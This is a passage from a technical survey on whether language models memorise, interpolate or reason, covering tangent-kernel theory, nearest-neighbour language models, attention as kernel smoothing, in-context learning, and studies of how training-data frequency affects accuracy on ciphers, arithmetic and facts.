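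Their other results suggest that the limits depend on details of training. With more than two marks per row, plain gradient descent no longer gave reliable answers outside the training set, but switching to Adam, a more complex optimiser, fixed this. A network whose structure they designed for the row-filling task learned from rows with 10 marks and had an error of about 10⁻⁷ on rows with 20. A slight change to its architecture stopped it from converging on a solution. Gradient descent can evidently find a general procedure, though it did so unreliably in these experiments.

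### When the kernel stays fixed

The kernel account makes real predictions if the tangent kernel stays the same throughout training. In 2018 Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved that this happens in infinitely wide networks with suitable random starting weights, and named the kernel the neural tangent kernel. If the starting output is zero and the loss is squared error, the fully trained network's predictions are

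f(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ Y

where X stands for all the training inputs, Y for their answers, and K(X, X) for the table of similarities between every pair of training inputs. For the model y = wx, the three parts are 3, 1 and 2, which multiply to 6. Someone can therefore calculate the trained model's answer without training it.

Researchers call this the lazy regime. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a lazy network as one that keeps a fixed representation and so behaves like a kernel machine. In the rich or feature-learning regime, the network develops task-specific representations. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) shows both regimes in a simplified model of a network. The simplified network behaves as a linear model when its kernel is constant, but it can learn data-dependent representations when the kernel changes as quickly as the loss.

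A fixed kernel can be enough for an easy task. Calder (2021), in *Gradient Kernel Regression*, used the tangent kernel of a network with random weights to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, and got 99% right. The network matched this only after training. Fixed kernels have done less well on harder problems. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, cite earlier experiments in which fixed kernels performed well with a few hundred examples but fell short on standard tasks.

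### Fine-tuning with a fixed kernel

Malladi and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning a language model is lazy. They used RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model pretrained to fill in missing words, and 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. They phrased each task as filling in a missing word. To classify a review, for instance, they added "It was" and a blank, and compared the probabilities the model gave to "great" and "terrible". They compared ordinary fine-tuning with a predictor that used the pretrained model's tangent kernel and left the model's weights unchanged. The table shows average accuracy on some of the tasks, with 64 examples per class.

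| Task | What the model decides | Fine-tuning | Fixed kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Whether a sentence is positive | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| AG News | The topic of a news article | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| QNLI | Whether a passage answers a question | 72.8% | 67.3% |
| SNLI | Whether one sentence implies another | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| TREC | What type of question someone is asking | 93.2% | 77.8% |

The kernel consistently performed comparably to fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks across all the settings. Similar scores don't show that fine-tuning worked the same way, so Malladi and colleagues also checked whether a linear approximation around the pretrained weights recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and whether the kernel was roughly the same after fine-tuning. Eight tasks consistently met these conditions. They chose the thresholds by hand, and the one for the kernel was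 generous, allowing an average relative change of up to 2.

When they replaced the missing-word prompt with a new output layer, the gap between the kernel and fine-tuning grew to as much as 16 percentage points on tasks where it had been 3. Their theoretical explanation is that fine-tuning barely has to move the weights when the pretrained model can already almost solve the task as a missing-word problem. The prompt for TREC was only a colon next to the blank, and they suggest that this gave the model too little information.

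More recently, *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reported a similar but weaker result, that a language model's kernel changes during fine-tuning but keeps nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the kernels before and after. A kernel can grow without changing direction. If the model is y = uvx and starts with u = v = 0.1, training on the same single example multiplies its tangent kernel by 200, but all similarities grow in the same proportion and the initial kernel still predicts 6 at x = 3. A cosine of 0.99 is a less exact match, since it allows a component in a new direction of about 14% of the kernel's size, which could matter for a few answers even if it hardly affects the average.

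In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) penalised RoBERTa for moving away from its pretrained weights, to keep fine-tuning close to the fixed-kernel prediction. On a test of whether sentences are grammatical, a moderate penalty reduced the distance between the fine-tuned model and its linear approximation from 1.47 to 1.12 and left accuracy at about 80%. On a sentiment test, weak penalties increased the distance, and only stronger ones reduced it. The penalty can therefore move fine-tuning towards the lazy regime, often with little loss of accuracy. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning is already in that regime, and Rahimi Afzal and colleagues note that it sometimes isn't.

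### Pretraining from random weights

A kernel that stays fixed during fine-tuning still comes from pretraining. Malladi and colleagues' predictor sums over a few dozen or a few hundred fine-tuning examples, not over the pretraining corpus. Their result is evidence about how little some fine-tuning changes a model, but it does not bear on whether the pretrained model retrieves, interpolates or reasons.

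The evidence, most of it indirect, suggests that the kernel does not stay fixed during pretraining. Induction heads, which copy repeated sequences from the prompt, form abruptly during pretraining. Their formation is hard to explain in the lazy regime, where a network's internal representations barely change from their random starting point.

Grokking also suggests that the kernel changes. In grokking, a small network first fits its training examples and only much later begins to answer unseen ones correctly. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) cites an interpretation of this delay as a shift from a lazy, kernel-like regime to a rich one. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies a similar two-stage picture to modular addition (addition on a clock face). A small network memorises in the early stage,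 and its representation comes to fit the task in the later one. If the network learns by gradient descent, Domingos's formula holds in both stages, so the fact that it holds does not show whether the network has memorised the sums or learned to add.

Theorists who use fixed kernels to study language models also acknowledge the problem. *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (2025) derives a rate at which a transformer's error falls as computing power increases, but concedes that the rate may not be tight once the kernel starts to change. Researchers also disagree somewhat about terms. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that one can define features that evolve even in the lazy regime. That would make lazy networks less limited than critics suppose, but it would not show that large language models are lazy.

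Developers also often train language models with Adam, which adjusts the step for each parameter based on its past gradients. Courtois and colleagues could not derive a version of the theorem for Adam. Malladi and colleagues derived a kernel for the early stages of training with Adam, but they cite Littwin and Yang's finding that no kernel can describe Adam in general when each step uses a large batch of data.

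### An identity and a forecast

The path-kernel form is an identity that holds, apart from the error from finite steps, for any smooth model trained by gradient descent, including a network that recites its training data, a network that adds correctly and a straight line through the origin. No benchmark result could count for or against it, so it cannot support a deflationary account of language models over other accounts. If someone has saved the weights throughout training, it can still help trace an answer to training examples, which influence functions do by estimation.

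Researchers could test whether a language model's kernel stays fixed during training. They could compute the tangent kernel of a small transformer at its random starting weights, use it to predict the trained model's answers to eight-digit sums missing from the training data, and then train the model. If the predictions matched the model's answers, including its wrong digits, kernel regression would explain how the model adds. If the predictions failed and only a kernel computed from the trained weights matched the answers, the explanation would have to include how training produced that kernel. On present evidence, a fixed kernel describes some light fine-tuning well but is probably wrong for pretraining, where language models acquire most of their knowledge.

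## Nearest-neighbour and kernel models of prediction from context

In *Generalization through Memorization*, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) built a similarity-based predictor, the nearest-neighbour language model, on top of a trained transformer and measured what it added. They ran the transformer over a corpus and, at every position, stored the vector it computed for the text so far, together with the token that came next. To continue a new text, the model computes that text's vector and finds the closest stored vectors. It gives the token stored with each one a weight proportional to exp(−d), where d is the distance between the vectors (squared, in most of their tests), and adds up the weights for each token.

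Suppose the new text is "The tired dog" and the three closest stored contexts are at distances 1, 2 and 3. The values of exp(−d) are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.050, and dividing each by their total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If "slept" came after the first and third contexts and "barked" after the second, the vote is 0.76 for "slept" and 0.24 for "barked". The model then mixes the vote with the network's prediction. Khandelwal and colleagues found that giving the vote a weight of 0.25 worked best on Wikipedia text. With that weight, if the network gives "slept" a probability of 0.4, the mixture gives it 0.25 × 0.76 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.49. Liu and colleagues later mixed infini-gram's counts with a network's predictions in the same way.

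This is the voting version of kernel regression, with exp(−d) as the kernel and only the nearest 1,024 examples taking part.

### What the stored contexts add

The table shows perplexity, for which lower is better, with and without the stored contexts. The network had 247 million parameters.

| Training text | Stored contexts | Test text | Network alone | With stored contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
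| Wikipedia, 103 million tokens | The same text | Wikipedia | 18.65 | 16.12 |
| Books | The same text | Books | 11.89 | 10.89 |
| Wikipedia, 100 million tokens | Wikipedia, 2.9 billion tokens | Wikipedia | 19.59 | 13.73 |
| Wikipedia, 2.9 billion tokens | Books | Books | 34.84 | 20.47 |

In the first two rows, the network had already trained on everything in the store, so the improvement did not come from extra data. In the third row, a network trained on the small set and given a large store did better than one trained on all 2.9 billion tokens, which had a perplexity of 15.17.

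The stored contexts helped most with rare patterns such as names and facts. One test passage described Joseph Warbrick's rugby team and ended with "Having made a significant impact on the". The network gave the correct next word, "development", a probability of 0.124, and the neighbours gave it 0.998. Several neighbours contained the words "impact on the", but nearly all the weight went to a sentence about Warbrick himself. Mixing in an ordinary n-gram model instead improved perplexity by only about 0.2. (Liu and colleagues later got more from n-grams of unlimited length and much larger corpora.)

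Khandelwal and colleagues also trained a transformer to the interpolation regime, where it predicted its training text perfectly. Mixing its predictions with the original network's lowered perplexity by 0.1, whereas mixing in predictions from the stored contexts lowered it by 1.9. They conclude that a network can memorise its training text, but that doing so makes it worse at representing which contexts are alike.

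Another possible explanation is that the network lacked room for all those examples. Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, tested how much of the gain depends on storing them. The nearest-neighbour vote uses vectors from an earlier point in the last layer than the network's own prediction does. Xu and colleagues kept using vectors from this earlier point but replaced the store, which had about 5,000 entries for every token in the vocabulary, with a learned matrix that has one vector per token. The matrix recovered more than half of the gain, lowering perplexity from 21.75 to 20.35, while the full store reached about 19.1. Much of the benefit therefore came from combining predictions made from two points in the same network, without looking up any examples.

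They also found that an approximate search for neighbours worked better than an exact one, possibly because the errors reduce reliance on individual examples. The store helped weaker networks more than stronger ones.

### Better prediction without better reasoning

Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, added stored contexts to three larger models. One store held 610 million tokens of Wikipedia, reviews and news, and the other 200 million tokens from mathematics textbooks. The table shows the effect of the textbooks on perplexity and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems.

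| Model | Textbook perplexity, alone | With textbooks stored | GSM8K, alone | With textbooks stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7.90 | 7.23 | 14.8% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.36 | 5.22 | 45.7% | 45.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 5.64 | 5.59 | 36.3% | 36.6% |

Perplexity improved for every model, but mathematical problem-solving didn't. The stored contexts helped slightly on most tests of sentiment, topic and simple inference, and mostly lowered scores on tests that require combining facts. Geng and colleagues conclude that the method hurts reasoning. Many of the differences are below one percentage point, so a safer conclusion is that the method didn't help reasoning.

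In one of their examples, a question lists three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets, and asks how many instruments there are. The network alone correctly answered 11, but the nearest stored contexts favoured 10. Those contexts, such as one about the completion time of a delivery route, were also followed by a number but didn't involve the same calculation.

In a further test, Geng and colleagues put the test questions and their answers in the store. Llama 3's score rose from 55.8% to 95.6% on multiple-choice science questions, but only from 25.1% to 49.9% on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages. They take this as evidence that retrieval is not the only problem. But in their main experiments the neighbours had at most 30% of the weight. If the same limit applied here and the network gave 0.6 to a wrong token and almost nothing to the right one, the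 wrong token would still have the higher combined probability, 0.42 against about 0.30, even if every neighbour supported the right one.

If a language model solved problems by nearest-neighbour voting over its training text, we might expect adding a more exact version of that vote to help. The results count somewhat against this account, though the stores were small compared with a pretraining corpus. Cheng and colleagues' lookup table did improve reasoning scores, but they trained the network together with the table, so the network's layers could adapt to it.

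### Similarity that the network supplies

The stored vectors come from the last of the transformer's 16 layers, after the network has done nearly all its processing of the context. If sums with the same total had similar vectors, the network would have done the addition before any neighbours were retrieved, like the kernel in the earlier example that does the addition itself. The nearest-neighbour model therefore relies on much of what a deflationary account was meant to explain.

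Khandelwal and colleagues similarly separate recognising similar contexts from predicting the next word, and suggest that networks are better at the first. For example, someone who speaks English knows that "Dickens is the author of" and "Dickens wrote" should have nearly the same continuations, even if they don't know any of his books. On this view, voting can replace some of the network's knowledge of facts, but the network is still needed to judge which contexts are similar.

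An ordinary language model also has no such store, as the statistician Cosma Shalizi points out in his notes *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023). His first sketch of a language model finds training contexts that resemble the current one and samples from what followed them. He then lists the sketch's problems, including that the program does not keep its training data for comparison and that "similar" still needs a definition.

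Shalizi nevertheless favours the psychologist Alison Gopnik's view that a language model is more like a library catalogue than a mind. He finds the success of nearest-neighbour models very suggestive of this view, but acknowledges that Xu and colleagues' results complicate the case for it.

### Attention as kernel smoothing

Kernel smoothing also occurs inside every standard transformer, where it works on the prompt instead of the training text. In attention, each position produces a query, and the positions it can look back at supply keys and values, all of them vectors. The output at a position with query q is

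Σ exp(q · kᵢ) vᵢ / Σ exp(q · kᵢ)

where kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value at position i. (In practice, the program also divides each dot product by a constant.) If three keys have dot products of 3, 2 and 1 with the query, their values get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the same as for the three neighbours above.

E. A. Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson independently proposed this kind of weighted average in 1964, with a general kernel in place of the exponential. *Transformer Dissection* (Tsai, Bai and colleagues, 2019) described attention as a kernel smoother, and Shalizi believes it was the first publication to do so. He thinks "attention" is a misleading name because human attention is selective and depends on a person's state, whereas this operation gives every available vector some weight based only on similarity.

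Shalizi contrasts "It's Just Kernel Smoothing" with "You Can Do That with Just Kernel Smoothing!?!", and doesn't conclude that language models are unimpressive. He notes that able researchers worked on kernel methods for years without achieving anything comparable.

Shalizi also proposes an experiment to test how much good prediction achieves by itself. Researchers would give Lempel–Ziv, a compression algorithm that builds a dictionary of repeated sequences, as much memory as a large language model uses for its weights. They would run it over the same corpus, turn it into a text generator and install it in a chatbot. With enough text, its perplexity should approach the best possible, though Shalizi is unsure whether the whole web is enough. Any remaining difference between the two chatbots' abilities would then have to come from something other than perplexity. Geng and colleagues' results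 suggest that such a difference is likely. Shalizi has found only partial attempts at the experiment, which used ordinary compression software.

In textbook kernel smoothing, a statistician chooses the kernel, usually one that gives two points the same score in either order. A transformer instead learns the matrices that turn a position's vector into its query and key. Because the two matrices differ, one token can be relevant to another without the reverse being true. *Transformers are Deep Infinite-Dimensional Non-Mercer Binary Kernel Machines* (2021) presents a proof that attention can learn any kernel in a broad class that includes asymmetric ones.

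In a stack of layers, later smoothers compare vectors that earlier ones have changed. An induction head, for instance, relies on what an earlier head has recorded. Each layer also runs several smoothers in parallel and passes their combined output through a feed-forward network. Shalizi notes that a large enough feed-forward network can approximate any reasonably smooth function, even with a single hidden layer. "Kernel smoothing" is therefore an accurate name for one repeated step, but it sets almost no limit on what the whole stack can compute.

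### Learning from examples in the prompt

If a prompt contains several film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" and then an unlabelled one, the labelled reviews look like a small training set. In *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that the model compares the new review with each labelled one and takes a weighted vote of their labels.

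They prove that an ideal predictor approaches this behaviour as the number of examples grows. The proof assumes that pretraining text comes from hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved state changes at random and determines how likely each token is. More examples cannot reduce the error bound below a floor that depends on how far the task is from the pretraining text.

Han and colleagues then examined GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 448 attention heads. For each head, they weighted each example's label by the head's attention to that example, and checked whether the resulting vote matched GPT-J's answer.

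| Task | GPT-J's accuracy | Match, best head for each task | Match, one head for all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 80.5% | 86.4% | 81.7% |
| Sentiment (Rotten Tomatoes) | 67.1% | 83.6% | 71.4% |
| Inference (MNLI) | 38.3% | 62.8% | 62.2% |
| Hateful tweets | 53.9% | 76.8% | 74.0% |
| Ironic tweets | 51.9% | 73.2% | 64.2% |
| Offensive tweets | 54.2% | 76.8% | 74.0% |

The first column of matches benefits from picking the best of 448 heads after seeing the answers, much like Nguyen's choice of n-gram rules. The last column is a fairer test, but all the tasks except MNLI have only two labels, so if GPT-J gave one label 74% of the time, a head that always voted for it would match 74% of its answers. GPT-J also scored barely above 50% on the tweets, so there is little learning to explain there. The results for SST-2 are the most persuasive, but they show only that a head's weights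 contain enough information to predict most answers, not that GPT-J uses them this way.

Han and colleagues name two findings that their account can't explain. The order of the examples affects a model's answers, although a weighted vote is the same in any order. Models also often perform well when the examples have random labels, which should make the vote useless.

Voting can only produce labels that occur in the prompt, which is a more basic problem. Given "France: Paris", "Japan: Tokyo" and "Italy:", a language model can answer "Rome", which has no votes. Averaging may still play a part if the model averages vectors that represent something like "capital of" and later layers combine the average with "Italy". But the average would then only identify the task, and the answer would depend mostly on the learned vectors and later layers.

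### Gradient descent inside a layer

Linear attention, a small change to attention that omits the exponential and the division by the total, can go beyond the answers in the prompt. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proved that one layer of linear attention can carry out exactly one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt.

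The simplest case is a linear model, y = wx, that starts at w = 0. One step of size η on N examples, with half the average squared error as the loss, gives the prediction

y(x) = (η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

This is also a linear attention layer in which x is the query, the xᵢ are the keys and the yᵢ are the values. Suppose the prompt contains 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and the query is 3. The dot products are 3 and 6, so the weighted sum of the values is 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30. With η = 0.4, η/N is 0.2 and the prediction is 6, which is correct for doubling. A kernel smoother would divide by the total weight and predict 30/9 ≈ 3.3. Its prediction could not exceed 4 with any non-negative weights, because it is an average of 2 and 4.

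However, the step size has to suit the data. With the same η and the examples 2 → 4 and 4 → 8, the prediction for 3 is 24 instead of 6. A layer that works this way should therefore fail predictably when the scale of the inputs changes.

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on prompts with 10 examples, each consisting of 10 numbers and an answer. A new random linear rule determined the answers in each prompt. The trained layer's weights matched the construction in the proof, and its errors equalled those of one gradient descent step, including on inputs with a different scale from those in training. Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent by adjusting for the curvature of the loss in each direction. Adding feed-forward layers let the models learn non-linear rules.

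These models show that a prediction can take the form of a sum over examples and still follow a rule that never occurred in training. But von Oswald and colleagues trained them only on regression and expect their findings to explain just a limited part of in-context learning. *From Words to Numbers* (2024) says that researchers still disagree about the extent to which pretrained transformers carry out gradient descent.

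### Larger models and unfamiliar rules

*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests pretrained models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The prompts gave example inputs and outputs of new mathematical functions, and the models had to predict further outputs. Their errors were well below those of a predictor that copies the output of the nearest example, and generally close to those of Gaussian-process regression, which weights examples by their similarity to the query and adjusts for their similarity to one another, so that two nearly identical examples do not count double. On functions that vary quickly, the models outperformed Gaussian-process regression when they had only a few examples.

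The comparison rules out simple copying and is consistent with a more sophisticated form of kernel regression. But it covers only the models' outputs, and any good method would make similar predictions from the same examples. The 32-billion-parameter model was not significantly better than the 14-billion-parameter one, and both are much smaller than today's leading models.

A competing explanation is that the model compresses the examples into one internal "task vector" and applies it to the query. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that this vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. Kernel regression also uses a weighted sum, but its weights depend on the query, whereas a model could form a task vector before processing the query. The linear layer above fits both descriptions, because it gives the same result whether it compares the query with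 each example or first adds up the products xᵢyᵢ and then multiplies the total by the query.

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, examined why a model should learn new rules at all. In one of their cases, the training prompts use only 16 linear rules. The best strategy on these prompts is to store all 16 and average their answers, giving each rule t the weight

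wₜ = exp(−Eₜ / 2ε²)

where Eₜ is the rule's total squared error on the prompt's examples and ε is the amount of noise in the data. This is nearest-neighbour voting over rules instead of contexts. Given a seventeenth rule, it would answer mainly with whichever stored rules fit best.

Turnbull and Simon used kernel regression with a fixed kernel, treating each whole prompt as one input. As the number of training prompts grows, the predictor first learns the average rule. It then comes close to ordinary regression on the examples in the prompt, which also works for new rules. According to their theory, which agrees well with experiments on up to 50,000 prompts, it finally shifts towards the 16 memorised rules and gets worse on new ones. The earlier, general method is approximately a simplified version of this memorised solution.

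A fixed kernel can thus learn to follow rules it has never seen, so in-context learning does not by itself show that a network has developed new features. A system can also generalise even though its training objective rewards memorising. Turnbull and Simon removed some of the finer statistical structure from the set of training rules, without changing the number of rules, and found that transformers memorised much later. It is unclear which stage a large language model has reached. Finding out would require a list of the tasks in its pretraining corpus, which is much harder to compile than a list of 16 linear rules.

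## Whether accuracy follows frequency in the training data

All four families of deflationary models predict that a language model is more accurate on material that appeared more often in its training data. For common material, an n-gram model has more reliable counts, a retriever has more copies to rebuild an answer from, and a kernel machine or latent-space interpolator has more training examples close to the question. By contrast, a system that carries out a general procedure such as long multiplication without mistakes should do equally well on common and rare numbers.

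### Numbers and facts

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested the prediction on GPT-J, whose training corpus is public. They counted how often each number occurs in that corpus and asked GPT-J to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50. They then compared its accuracy when the first number was in the most common tenth with its accuracy when the first number was in the rarest tenth.

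With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplications right, and its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher on the numbers most common in its training data than on the rarest. It therefore scored at least 77.6% on the most common numbers and at most 22.4% on the rarest. On addition problems, it got 88.2% right and the gap was 16.8 points. Small and round numbers are both common in text and easy to multiply, which may explain part of the gap, and Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim. But GPT-J also did over 20 points better with 24 than with 23, although the two numbers are almost the same size.

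The gap is a poor measure of how much a model relies on frequency, because it has to be small when the model gets nearly everything wrong or nearly everything right. In one test, the researchers replaced the word for the operation with "#", so that GPT-J had to infer multiplication from the examples. Going from 2 examples to 16 raised its accuracy from 3.1% to 11.0% and the gap from 14.1 to 39.6 points. They suggest that growing gaps are a further sign of reliance on patterns in the training data. But the gap could not have been 39.6 points when accuracy was 3.1%, because a score of 39.6% on one tenth of the numbers alone would bring the average to almost 4%. When GPT-J converted decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, its accuracy was 99.6% after eight examples, and the gap disappeared.

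In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and over 55% when there were around 10,000.

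The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell significantly on the questions that had many relevant documents in the original training data. This is good evidence that frequency causes the difference in accuracy, because they changed the documents and kept the questions the same.

Lower accuracy on rare facts is not evidence against reasoning, since nobody can work out Dante's birthplace from first principles. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that a BLOOM model would need over 10^18 parameters to match people on rare facts, although those people had the relevant text in front of them. When the researchers gave smaller models the right paragraph from Wikipedia, they no longer did worse on rare facts. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) extends this kind of frequency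 counting to newer models with up to 32 billion parameters.

### Common and rare ciphers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, going back to A after Z. With a shift of 13, "lazy" becomes "ynml". With a shift of 2, it becomes "ncba". A person decodes either one by counting back the right number of places for each letter, so someone who can do one can do the other. But people often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers in online forums, and it is about 60 times as common in internet text as a shift of 2.

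In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 100 ordinary sentences to decode at each of the 25 possible alphabet shifts, without asking it to write out its working. At the three most common shifts, it decoded 82% correctly for a shift of 1, 76% for a shift of 3 (the one Julius Caesar used) and at least 50% for a shift of 13. It scored below 3% at every other shift, including 2% at a shift of 2. GPT-3.5 scored 21% at 13 and zero everywhere else, so GPT-4 improved on all three common shifts but barely on the rare ones.

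The failure at a shift of 2 also counts against a simple interpolation account, because 2 lies between 1 and 3. Frequency does not fully explain the results either, because GPT-4 did better at shifts of 1 and 3 than at 13, which is by far the most common shift in the corpus that McCoy and colleagues searched. They suggest that GPT-4's training data may have had a different mix of documents from that corpus.

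They found similar differences in other tasks:

| Task | Common version | GPT-4 | Rare version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
| Apply a formula | 9/5 × x + 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | 7/5 × x + 31 | 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Encode a sentence | Pig Latin | 39% | The same with an invented ending | 13% |

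The corpus mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but descending order only about 1.5 times as often as ascending order. GPT-4 sorted 80% of lists of numbers correctly in descending order and 82% in ascending order, so it had no general difficulty with sorting backwards.

### Likely and unlikely answers

GPT-4 also did better when the correct answer was a likely piece of text. At a shift of 13, it decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of sentences with unlikely words in a scrambled order. McCoy and colleagues had predicted this from Bayes' rule:

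P(answer | coded text) ∝ P(coded text | answer) × P(answer)

One of the coded sentences was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", and GPT-4 changed the last word to "own". Suppose that GPT-4's decoding of the cipher favours "owl" by 50 to 1, but "own" is 1,000 times as likely to follow "a bridge of their". Multiplying the two favours "own" by 20 to 1. A perfect decoder would give "own" a probability of zero given the coded text, however likely the word was in that context. The effect of word likelihood therefore shows that GPT-4's decoding was uncertain.

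*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes a way to isolate such expectations. Small models receive random strings, and the candidate answers are the 26 possible shifts, including no shift. The strings contain no message, so any consistent preference for one shift has to come from the model.

### Slips in a general procedure

People also recognise common words faster than rare ones and make fewer mistakes on familiar problems. Razeghi and colleagues suggest that a model may have to show no frequency gap before anyone can claim that it reasons, but people would not meet that standard either.

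A system that applies the same general procedure to every case, but imperfectly, can be much more accurate on familiar cases than on unfamiliar ones. Suppose it decodes each letter correctly 99% of the time at a familiar shift and 95% of the time at an unfamiliar one. It would then get 67% of 40-letter sentences completely right at the familiar shift (0.99^40) and 13% at the unfamiliar one (0.95^40). A 4-point difference per letter becomes a 54-point difference per sentence.

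GPT-4's errors at rare shifts were larger than slips of this kind. Correcting its answer took an average of 3.4 single-letter changes at a shift of 13, but 68.4 at a shift of 10. Given a coded sentence about a doctor of humanities, GPT-4 replied with the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. It had evidently stopped decoding the text and produced a famous passage instead, which fits approximate retrieval very well.

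The results changed when GPT-4 wrote out its working. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, had it decode seven-letter strings one letter at a time. Its average accuracy over all the shifts rose to 32%, after scores of zero at most shifts without the working. Three patterns then appeared together:

- Accuracy generally fell as the shift grew, then rose again between 20 and 25. This is what one would expect if GPT-4 made occasional mistakes in counting and could count in either direction, since going back 25 places is the same as going forward one.
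- Accuracy jumped at 13, even though 13 is the furthest shift from zero in both directions. This suggests that GPT-4 had memorised the common cipher.
- Accuracy ranged from 26% to 70% depending on how likely the answer was. The likeliest answers were common words such as "mariner", and the least likely were nonsense such as "xcbrouw".

Retrieval alone would not obviously be more accurate for a shift of 25 than for a shift of 20, unless the training text contained more examples of 25. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 used both memorisation and a noisy, probabilistic form of genuine reasoning, and Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends. When they gave GPT-4 the same task with numbers in place of letters, its accuracy was nearly perfect. So it could do the underlying arithmetic, and its difficulty with ciphers came from applying that arithmetic to letters.

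### Similar text and different tasks

The studies above counted particular numbers, names or tasks. Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023), in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, tested the broader claim that a model does better on tasks whose text resembles its training data. They measured similarity in six ways, including by pairs of neighbouring tokens, by meaning and by perplexity. They then compared each measure with the scores of three models, with up to 7 billion parameters, on varied multiple-choice tasks.

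None of the 30 correlations was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The strongest was −0.67, between one model's scores and how far a task's token pairs differed from those in the training data. It was in the expected direction and would have been significant if it had been the only test. Within individual tasks, questions that closely resembled some training document were not easier than the rest. The different measures of similarity did not correlate significantly with one another either.

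Similarity to the training data did matter when the task stayed the same. A model trained mostly on English could tell which of two forums a post came from, and it did worse as more of each post was translated into another language. But its accuracy was no better than chance when the task was to tell whether a post was from before or after noon, even though the text was about as similar to its training data as in the forum task, so a task can be very hard even when the text is familiar.

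Yauney and colleagues say they have not disproved the similarity hypothesis. *LMD3* (2024) replies that similarity can explain a significant part of performance "given the right measure and lens of analysis". That may be true, provided researchers choose the measure before they see the scores.

In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test by keeping the benchmarks fixed and changing the training text. They trained models with up to 3.36 billion parameters from scratch on four corpora and measured how well each corpus matched a benchmark's vocabulary:

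H = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

Here Q(w) is the share of the benchmark's words that are w, and P(w) is its share of the corpus. A one-bit drop in H means that the benchmark's words are twice as common in the corpus, on a geometric average. The largest models were trained on three of the corpora, and for these models the match in vocabulary correctly predicted the order of the scores on all eight benchmarks compared.

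They then filtered one corpus to keep the documents whose vocabulary best matched seven of the benchmarks, and trained each model on the same number of tokens. Accuracy on those benchmarks rose by about 14 percentage points per bit. Four other benchmarks showed no such trend, so the better match had not improved the models in general.

This is stronger evidence for a frequency effect than a comparison between tasks, which also differ in difficulty. But filtering for vocabulary also filters for subject matter, so the models may have learned more relevant facts as well as more relevant words. The models were also small and had no training in reasoning. Kim and colleagues scored them by which of several answer options they assigned the highest probability, and word frequencies could easily affect those probabilities.

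### Accuracy on tasks the training data barely contain

Accuracy at or near zero frequency is more informative than the size of the gap between common and rare tasks. A model that can only retrieve whole answers should do no better than chance there, whereas a model with a general procedure should often succeed, even if it makes more mistakes than on common tasks. The early studies did not measure this. The "rare" numbers in the study of GPT-J still occur millions of times in its training data, and Kandpal and colleagues discarded questions with no relevant documents because they suspected their software had failed to recognise a name. The test with an invented version of Pig Latin comes closer to measuring it. GPT-4's 13% accuracy was low but is hard to explain by retrieval of whole answers, though the model only had to use a new ending in a familiar procedure.

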